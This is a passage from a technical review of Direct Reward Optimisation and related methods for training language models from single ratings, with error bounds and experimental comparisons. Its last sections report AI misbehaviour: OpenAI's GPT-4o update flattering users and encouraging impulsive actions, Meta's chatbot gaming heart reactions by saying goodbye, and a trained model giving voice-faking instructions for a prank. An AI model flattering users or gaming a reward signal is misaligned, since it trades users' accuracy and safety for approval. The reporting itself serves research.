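An error in V changes what the policy learns. If V stays fixed at 0 in the example, the two gaps at the optimal policy are both 0.620 and the loss is 0.192. Lowering the good answer's probability from 0.731 to about 0.657 reduces the loss to 0.168. When V is too low, both answers look better than expected, so training pushes equally towards every answer in the data, which draws the policy towards the data's 50/50 mix. The policy moves away from that mix if V is too high. At V = 1, the loss is lowest when the good answer's probability is about 0.79.

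Proposition 1 limits the damage. If π_V is the best policy for a fixed V, then for every answer

|log[π_V(y|x) / π*(y|x)]| ≤ (2/τ) · max |(V^π_V(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|,

where V^π_V is the best value function for π_V and the maximum is over all answers. The first factor is the error in V, and the second measures how far the policy has moved from the data. With V at 0 in the example, the factors are 0.552 and 0.315, so the bound is 0.348. The largest actual difference is 0.242, for the bad answer. Because of the 1/τ, the same error in V can do ten times the harm at τ = 0.1.

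When the data come from the policy itself, the second factor is zero and a wrong V does no lasting harm. Policy-gradient methods usually use such data, and they subtract a value function, called a baseline, only to make the updates less noisy. The baseline has no effect on the average update, because raising the probability of one answer lowers the others. With offline data, the effects of V no longer cancel. At the optimum in the example, the term with V supplies slightly more than half of the push towards the good answer that balances the regularisation. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, including Tang and Munos, describes a similar effect in a simpler algorithm that weights each answer by r − V. Lowering V puts more emphasis on high-reward answers, and raising it penalises low-reward ones more.

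The value function can also correct for some biases in user ratings. If a certain kind of prompt attracts ratings one point higher whatever the answer, V* rises by one point and π* stays the same. If V learns these patterns, DRO can therefore correct for differences in the share of positive ratings across uses, and for the mood of earlier turns, which are part of the prompt. It cannot correct in this way for users' liking for flattery, which is a property of the answer, or for missing ratings on clarifying questions.

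### DRO-V: training two networks

DRO-V, the main version of the method, uses one neural network for the policy and another for the value function. Gradient descent changes both in proportion to the same gap δ:

- value network: V(x) moves in the direction of δ · ∇V(x)
- policy network: the policy moves in the direction of τ · δ · ∇log π(y|x)

If an answer's reward is higher than the two networks imply, δ is positive, and both the value of the prompt and the probability of the answer rise. Suppose training in the example starts from the reference policy with V = 0. The gaps are 1 and 0, so V rises. Once V reaches the average reward of 0.5, the gaps are 0.5 and −0.5. Their effects on V cancel, but they now push the policy towards the good answer and away from the bad one. As the policy moves, V rises to 0.620.

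One can also write the policy's update in two parts, as

τ · [(r − V) · ∇log π − (τ/2) · ∇(log(π/π_ref))²].

The first part is an ordinary policy-gradient step. The second is the squared penalty from the work on pairs, which on offline data differs from a KL penalty. Richemond and colleagues divide the whole update by τ. Otherwise a change in τ would also change how fast the policy learns relative to V, and they suspected that such an imbalance made the loss hard to minimise. (Their pseudocode omits the τ that should remain in front of the penalty after this division. At τ = 1, the default in their experiments, the omission makes no difference.)

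They expected that the policy and the value function might share one network, but two separate networks worked better. Separate values for different prompts also worked better than one value for a whole batch.

Later criticism focuses mainly on the second network. Matrenok and colleagues argue that joint training gives up the simplicity and stability that made methods such as DPO attractive. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, add that errors in the value estimate can bias the policy, especially when the data differ from what the policy would write. Proposition 1 supports the claim about bias, but the claim about instability is less certain. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, the log-probability is that score minus a normalising term for the prompt. V can absorb that term, which makes δ linear in the unknowns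 and the loss convex, so every local minimum is global, though this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

Both groups propose ways to avoid learning V. Matrenok and colleagues replace an answer's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the partition function is τ(exp(1/τ) − 1) for every prompt. Their method needs a reward model or another automatic way to score new answers, so a log of user ratings alone is not enough.

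Faye and colleagues estimate the partition function by summing π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) over the dataset's answers to a prompt. The resulting target policy divides all its probability among those answers. If there is only one, its target probability is 1 whatever its rating, and the method simply imitates it. The method therefore needs several rated answers per prompt, which single-trajectory data lack.

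### DRO-P: training the policy alone

Richemond and colleagues also tried to remove the value network. At the optimum, r − τ log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every answer to a prompt, namely V*. Putting the best value function V^π into the loss turns it into a measure of how much this quantity varies:

L(π) = ½ · average over prompts of Var[r(x,y) − τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from μ.

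A variance takes at least two answers to estimate. With two answers to each prompt, y₁ and y₂, the loss becomes

¼ · average of [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − τ(log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))]².

(The paper prints ½ instead of ¼ and draws the answers from π instead of μ.) If y₁ is the preferred answer, replacing the reward difference with 1 turns the bracket into 1 − τρ and gives IPO's loss up to a constant factor. Both DRO and IPO fit a squared error to the same optimum, but IPO has a second answer to cancel V.

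DRO-P, the policy-only version, keeps to one answer per prompt by taking the variance across a batch in which every answer belongs to a different prompt. This amounts to using a single V for the whole batch. Differences between easy and hard prompts then count as errors for the policy to remove, so the method finds π* only if V* is the same for every prompt. DRO-P did not collapse and could beat the SFT model (the fine-tuned starting point), but it was less competitive than DRO-V.

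*ShiQ* (2025), which Richemond co-wrote at Cohere, includes a baseline that uses the variance form with one policy network. The paper labels this baseline DRO-V although the loss has no value network, so its comparisons do not test the two-network method of 2024.

### KTO and the partition function

The main alternative to DRO for learning from single ratings was Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) had introduced three months earlier in *KTO*. They also argued that single ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than pairs, but they started from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge a result as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and react less and less to each further gain or loss.

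KTO needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable. It uses s = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the answer's reward and compares it with a reference point z₀, the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference over all prompts. The value of an answer is

- σ(τ(s − z₀)) if it is desirable
- σ(τ(z₀ − s)) if it is undesirable

and training maximises the average value. Two weights can make losses count more than gains, but both are 1 by default, so standard KTO keeps the reference point and the flattening curve without the loss aversion. The reference point discourages crude changes: if the policy raises a desirable answer's probability in a way that also raises the KL divergence, z₀ rises too and the gain disappears. Because generating new answers is slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ by matching prompts in a batch with answers to other prompts. They accept that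 this estimate is biased, on the grounds that people do not see all of a model's possible answers either.

The regularised optimum gives an answer's reward as τs + τ log Z(x), where Z is the partition function. If the average reward over all prompts is subtracted, the result still includes the difference between τ log Z(x) and its average. KTO omits this difference, which is exact only if Z is the same for every prompt. Richemond and colleagues call this a strong simplifying assumption that biases KTO towards suboptimal policies. Their analysis shows that a constant V biases DRO's own squared loss, but Proposition 1 applies only to that loss, not to KTO's.

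The two-answer example shows a larger difference between KTO and DRO. If the good answer is always labelled desirable and the bad one always undesirable, every KTO update raises the good answer's probability, whatever τ and z₀ are. The updates shrink as the probability approaches 1, but they continue past 0.731, where DRO converges. KTO therefore does not converge to π*, even with a single prompt, where Z cannot vary.

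Ethayarajh and colleagues defend this aim. They prove that adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt leaves π* unchanged but can change how much people value the answers, so a method that finds π* need not maximise human utility. They also show that when people disagree about two answers, DPO's best policy can favour the minority's choice if the reference policy favours it, whereas KTO's best policy gives the majority's choice if gains and losses have equal weight. KTO's updates shrink for examples that are very hard for the policy, so it tends to ignore mislabelled answers but may also ignore difficult, correct ones.

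Their experiments support using the reference point, z₀. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5% to 49.5%. The experiments also support learning from single ratings. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on one answer per prompt, with 72% less training data, won 63.1% of comparisons against the dataset's example answers, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so the result shows only that KTO did about as well as DPO.

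Matrenok and colleagues describe KTO as making the partition function irrelevant by changing the goal. On that reading, DRO's criticism is right if the goal is to maximise reward minus the KL penalty, since KTO does not solve that problem. But only a direct comparison, not this criticism, can show whether KTO's answers are worse for people.

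## Tests of DRO, 2024 to 2026

### The comparison with KTO

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with KTO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023 in which GPT-4 scored answers written by various language models. They split it into records of one prompt, one answer and one score, and rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1. The policies were T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. These SFT models also served as π_ref.

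The researchers trained the smaller policies for 40,000 steps and the larger ones for 20,000, with 32 answers per step. They saved a copy of each policy every 2,000 steps and kept the one that did best against the SFT model. They then used PaLM 2 to judge pairs of answers to five sets of 1,000 test prompts for helpfulness and how well they fulfilled the instruction.

| Win rate | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
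|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the SFT model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the SFT model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The results varied by about one percentage point between the five sets, so the choice of prompts does not explain DRO-V's lead. That figure does not include variation from retraining the models.

DRO-V's lead over KTO was smaller for the larger model. Moving from 770 million to 3 billion parameters raised KTO's win rate against the SFT model by 10.7 points and DRO-V's by 2.6. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the same lead in much larger models.

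Richemond and colleagues made some effort to be fair to KTO. They tried three regularisation strengths for it on the smaller model and used the best, while DRO-V ran at a default of τ = 1. That default also turned out to be the best of the three for DRO-V:

| τ | DRO-V against the SFT model | KTO against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 61.9% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 67.5% |

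DRO-V's worst setting did better against the SFT model than KTO's best setting did. But KTO's best value was the largest one tried, so a larger value might have worked better. The 3-billion-parameter comparison reused the same settings without another search.

The rescaled scores help explain why τ = 1 works for DRO. At the optimum, the probability of an answer scoring one standard deviation above the average, relative to that of an average answer to the same prompt, is multiplied by exp(1/τ). This factor is 2.7 at τ = 1 but only 1.2 at τ = 5, where the scores have little influence. At τ = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so small errors in the scores can have a large effect.

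A more serious problem is that the two methods learned from different information. For KTO, the researchers labelled an answer desirable if its score was above the average of its batch. The same answer could therefore be desirable in one batch and undesirable in another, and the labels did not distinguish an excellent answer from one just above average. DRO-V used the scores themselves, which is an advantage where graded scores exist. But a thumbs-up has no grades, so the experiment doesn't show which method would do better on thumbs-up data, which was the main motivation for DRO.

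UltraFeedback also differs from a user log in that it has several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers allowed a prompt to appear in more than one record. This makes V easier to learn than from a log with one answer per prompt, because the network is trained on the scores of different answers to the same prompt.

The judge may also have been biased towards longer answers. DRO-V's answer is the longer one in most of the eight pairs that the paper prints from the larger models. Asked to label a book review as good or bad, the KTO model answered in two words, while the DRO-V model wrote a paragraph about the reviewer's mixed feelings. Richemond and colleagues attribute the judge's choices to a combination of helpfulness and concision, but they do not report win rates adjusted for length. They acknowledge that the study is limited in scale and number of tasks.

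### What mattered inside DRO-V

Further experiments on the smaller model varied the learning rate, which made little difference over most of the range. When it changed for both networks together, the win rate against the SFT model stayed between 78.4% and 78.9%, except at the lowest learning rate, where it was 73.7%. When only the value network's learning rate changed, the win rate rose slightly with each increase, from 76.8% at the lowest setting to 79.1% at the highest.

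Separate networks mattered much more. After 10,000 training steps, the win rates against the SFT model were:

| | One value for the whole batch | Multiple values |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

When both used multiple values, the two-network version beat the one-network version 74.7% of the time. Multiple values helped only when V had its own network, which suggests that the shared network had not learned a useful value for each prompt. The two-network version with a single value beat the SFT model 72.1% of the time, so limiting V to a single value did much less harm than sharing a network.

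This result means that DRO-V needs a lot of memory. Training requires a value network as well as the policy and the reference, and the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights) by default stores two extra numbers for each of the value network's weights. The extra memory is a minor problem at 770 million parameters, but for a large language model it is a strong reason to look for another source of V.

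### ShiQ: reading the value from the policy

Richemond's later work at Cohere found one. *ShiQ* (short for "shifted Q") uses the fact that a language model writes one token at a time. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(ℓ(s,a) − v(s)), where v(s) = log Σ exp ℓ(s,a), summed over the vocabulary.

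Here s is the prompt and the text so far, a is the next token, and ℓ is the logit. The sum covers single tokens, not whole texts, so v(s) is easy to compute. If one adds the same number to every logit, v(s) rises by that number and the probabilities stay the same. The logits therefore have room to store an extra number at each step, and ShiQ trains them so that this number gives the value function:

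V*(x) = τ · [v(x) − v_ref(x)],

where v_ref is the same quantity for the reference model.

In the two-answer example at τ = 1, suppose each answer is a single token and the reference logits are both 0. ShiQ's solution has logits of 1 and 0. These give the right probabilities, 0.731 and 0.269, and raise v from 0.693 to 1.313, a difference of 0.620, which equals V*. Logits of 2 and 1 would give the same probabilities but a value of 1.620, so the loss would not be zero.

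Putting this expression for V into the DRO loss gives the simplest version of ShiQ, which has one squared error per answer. The full version applies the same equation from every token to the end of the answer. For the token at position t, the error is

r − τ log[π(rest of answer)/π_ref(rest of answer)] − τ · [v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)],

where s_t is the text before that token and r is the reward still to come. The final rating thus informs every token at once. In ordinary one-step Q-learning, it would first affect only the last token and then move back one token per update. The equation also allows rewards partway through an answer or conversation, which DRO cannot use because it treats the whole answer as one action.

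Subtracting v_ref gives training a sensible start. If all rewards were zero, the reference policy would already be optimal, and the subtraction makes its loss zero. Without the subtraction, training would change the logits for no benefit. The single-network version of DRO-V also took its values from the policy's logits, so a poor start may partly explain why it did badly.

The main test that included DRO used Cohere's R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers. Every 50 training steps, a separate reward model scored the policies' answers to 128 prompts. ShiQ and CoPG, which needs two answers per prompt, reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences. DPO and DRO covered a narrower range of rewards.

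This is weak evidence about DRO, because the baseline was the single-network variance form, not the two-network DRO-V. The simplest version of ShiQ is better evidence about DRO's equation, since it differs only in where V comes from. It performed about as well as full ShiQ in this test, while leaving out v_ref made results worse. DRO's squared error can therefore work at 7 billion parameters when the value comes from the logits, though this does not show how DRO-V would perform.

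The paper also prints each model's response to one request for help with faking a voice for a cruel prank. After 100 training steps, the DRO model refused throughout its response. After 600, it continued into an invented conversation in which it eventually gave instructions for faking a voice. A single sample cannot show how often this happened, but it shows that a higher reward does not establish that a model has become safer.

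The other large tests did not include DRO. On UltraFeedback, ShiQ again matched CoPG, and DPO reached similar rewards with a much higher KL divergence. On BFCL-V3, which tests whether a model can call the right software functions over several turns of a conversation, ShiQ earned more reward than multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG. ShiQ could learn from the reward at each turn, while the other two used only the total. The simplest version of ShiQ, applied from the start of each turn, did equally well, so the advantage seems to come from the per-turn rewards rather than from training on every token. The test set had only 40 conversations. Richemond and his co-authors note that all their experiments used offline data, and that ShiQ assumes a reliable reward model, which is rare in practice.

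### Other ways to supply the missing value

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (CoPG), avoid V by using a second answer. They minimise the two-answer form of the DRO loss, which needs a score for each answer but no label for the better one. They tested CoPG on a small bandit problem (a choice among a few actions with different rewards) and on summarisation, where they treated a learned reward model's scores as the true rewards.

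Two of DRO's four lead authors, Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos, later took the same approach. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) allows any number of answers per prompt and compares each answer's r − τ log(π/π_ref) with the average for the other answers. With only one answer, the loss reduces to DRO's. The paper focuses on two or more answers because this avoids learning a value function and may be simpler in practice. In a small example with answers from the reference policy, its method converged to π*, while ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty did not. These methods solve DRO's technical problem by using several answers per prompt instead of single-trajectory data.

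In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate V* before training. The reference model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and each solution receives a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. They then calculate the average in the formula for V* over those eight solutions. If two are correct and τ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 · log(0.25 · e² + 0.75), or about 0.48. The policy then writes one new solution at a time for each problem and learns from DRO's squared error, with V fixed at the estimate.

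Matrenok and colleagues had calculated that such an estimate can take an extremely large number of samples. It is feasible here because the rewards cannot exceed 1 and τ is fairly large. But training uses τ = 0.001, for which the true value in the example would be about 0.999, so the estimate is far off. Because the solutions come from the current policy, however, an error in V only makes the updates noisier. This is consistent with accuracy improving with the number of samples and levelling off at around eight.

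Training a model with 7 billion parameters took 11.0 hours with this method, compared with 20.5 for PPO, a standard method that also trains a value network, and 20.2 for GRPO, which compares several answers to each problem. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO. With smaller models the accuracies were about equal. Brantley and colleagues note that their method, unlike DRO, needs no value network, but they did not test the two against each other. Their method also needs an automatic way to grade new answers, which a log of thumbs-up ratings does not provide.

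Asymmetric REINFORCE treats V as a setting to tune, whereas in DRO it has one correct value. Arnal and colleagues proved that their simple algorithm improves the policy if V is no higher than the expected reward, and concluded that training on answers from another policy should rely more on good answers than on bad ones. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) connects the two views by showing that the baseline must equal V* if the goal is the KL-regularised optimum. Lowering it further is equivalent to adding a penalty that keeps the policy close to the answers in the data. In the two-answer example, setting V too low likewise drew the policy towards the data's 50/50 mix. This is an error if the aim is π*, but it can be useful protection when the data cover few of the possible answers.

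The practical benefit of asymmetric REINFORCE varies by test. In one off-policy setting in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), it averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on four of them, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but lower on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

### Are user ratings a good signal?

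All these experiments used scores from models or automatic checks. The case for DRO also assumes that ratings from ordinary users are worth learning from, and in 2025 two companies reported their results from trying this.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much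 focus on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the ratings, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

The ratings also did not reveal the problem before launch. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. A test that measures users' approval will favour a model that flatters them if they like flattery.

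Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more controlled test from Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can leave on a message from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a reaction, using a million examples, 10% of which had one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the actual rate of reactions.

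They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and differed only in the weight on the predicted reaction:

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

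The changes in reactions were measured in a live test with at least a million prompts per version. The 28% increase took the rate from 0.1% to about 0.128%. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to get more hearts by saying goodbye, sometimes in every turn, as the "bye" column shows. Both versions trained on the reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

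More worryingly, the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

User ratings contain information about what people like, and Meta's results show that a model can learn it, but ratings are a poor measure of accuracy or safety. Both companies used them as one signal among several and generated new answers during training, so neither case tests DRO directly. DRO's value function depends only on the prompt, so it would not remove users' preference for flattery or goodbyes. Because r can be any number, a developer could add separate scores for accuracy and safety to each rating before training.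 A person or another model would then have to assess every logged answer, which would remove part of the saving that made single ratings attractive.
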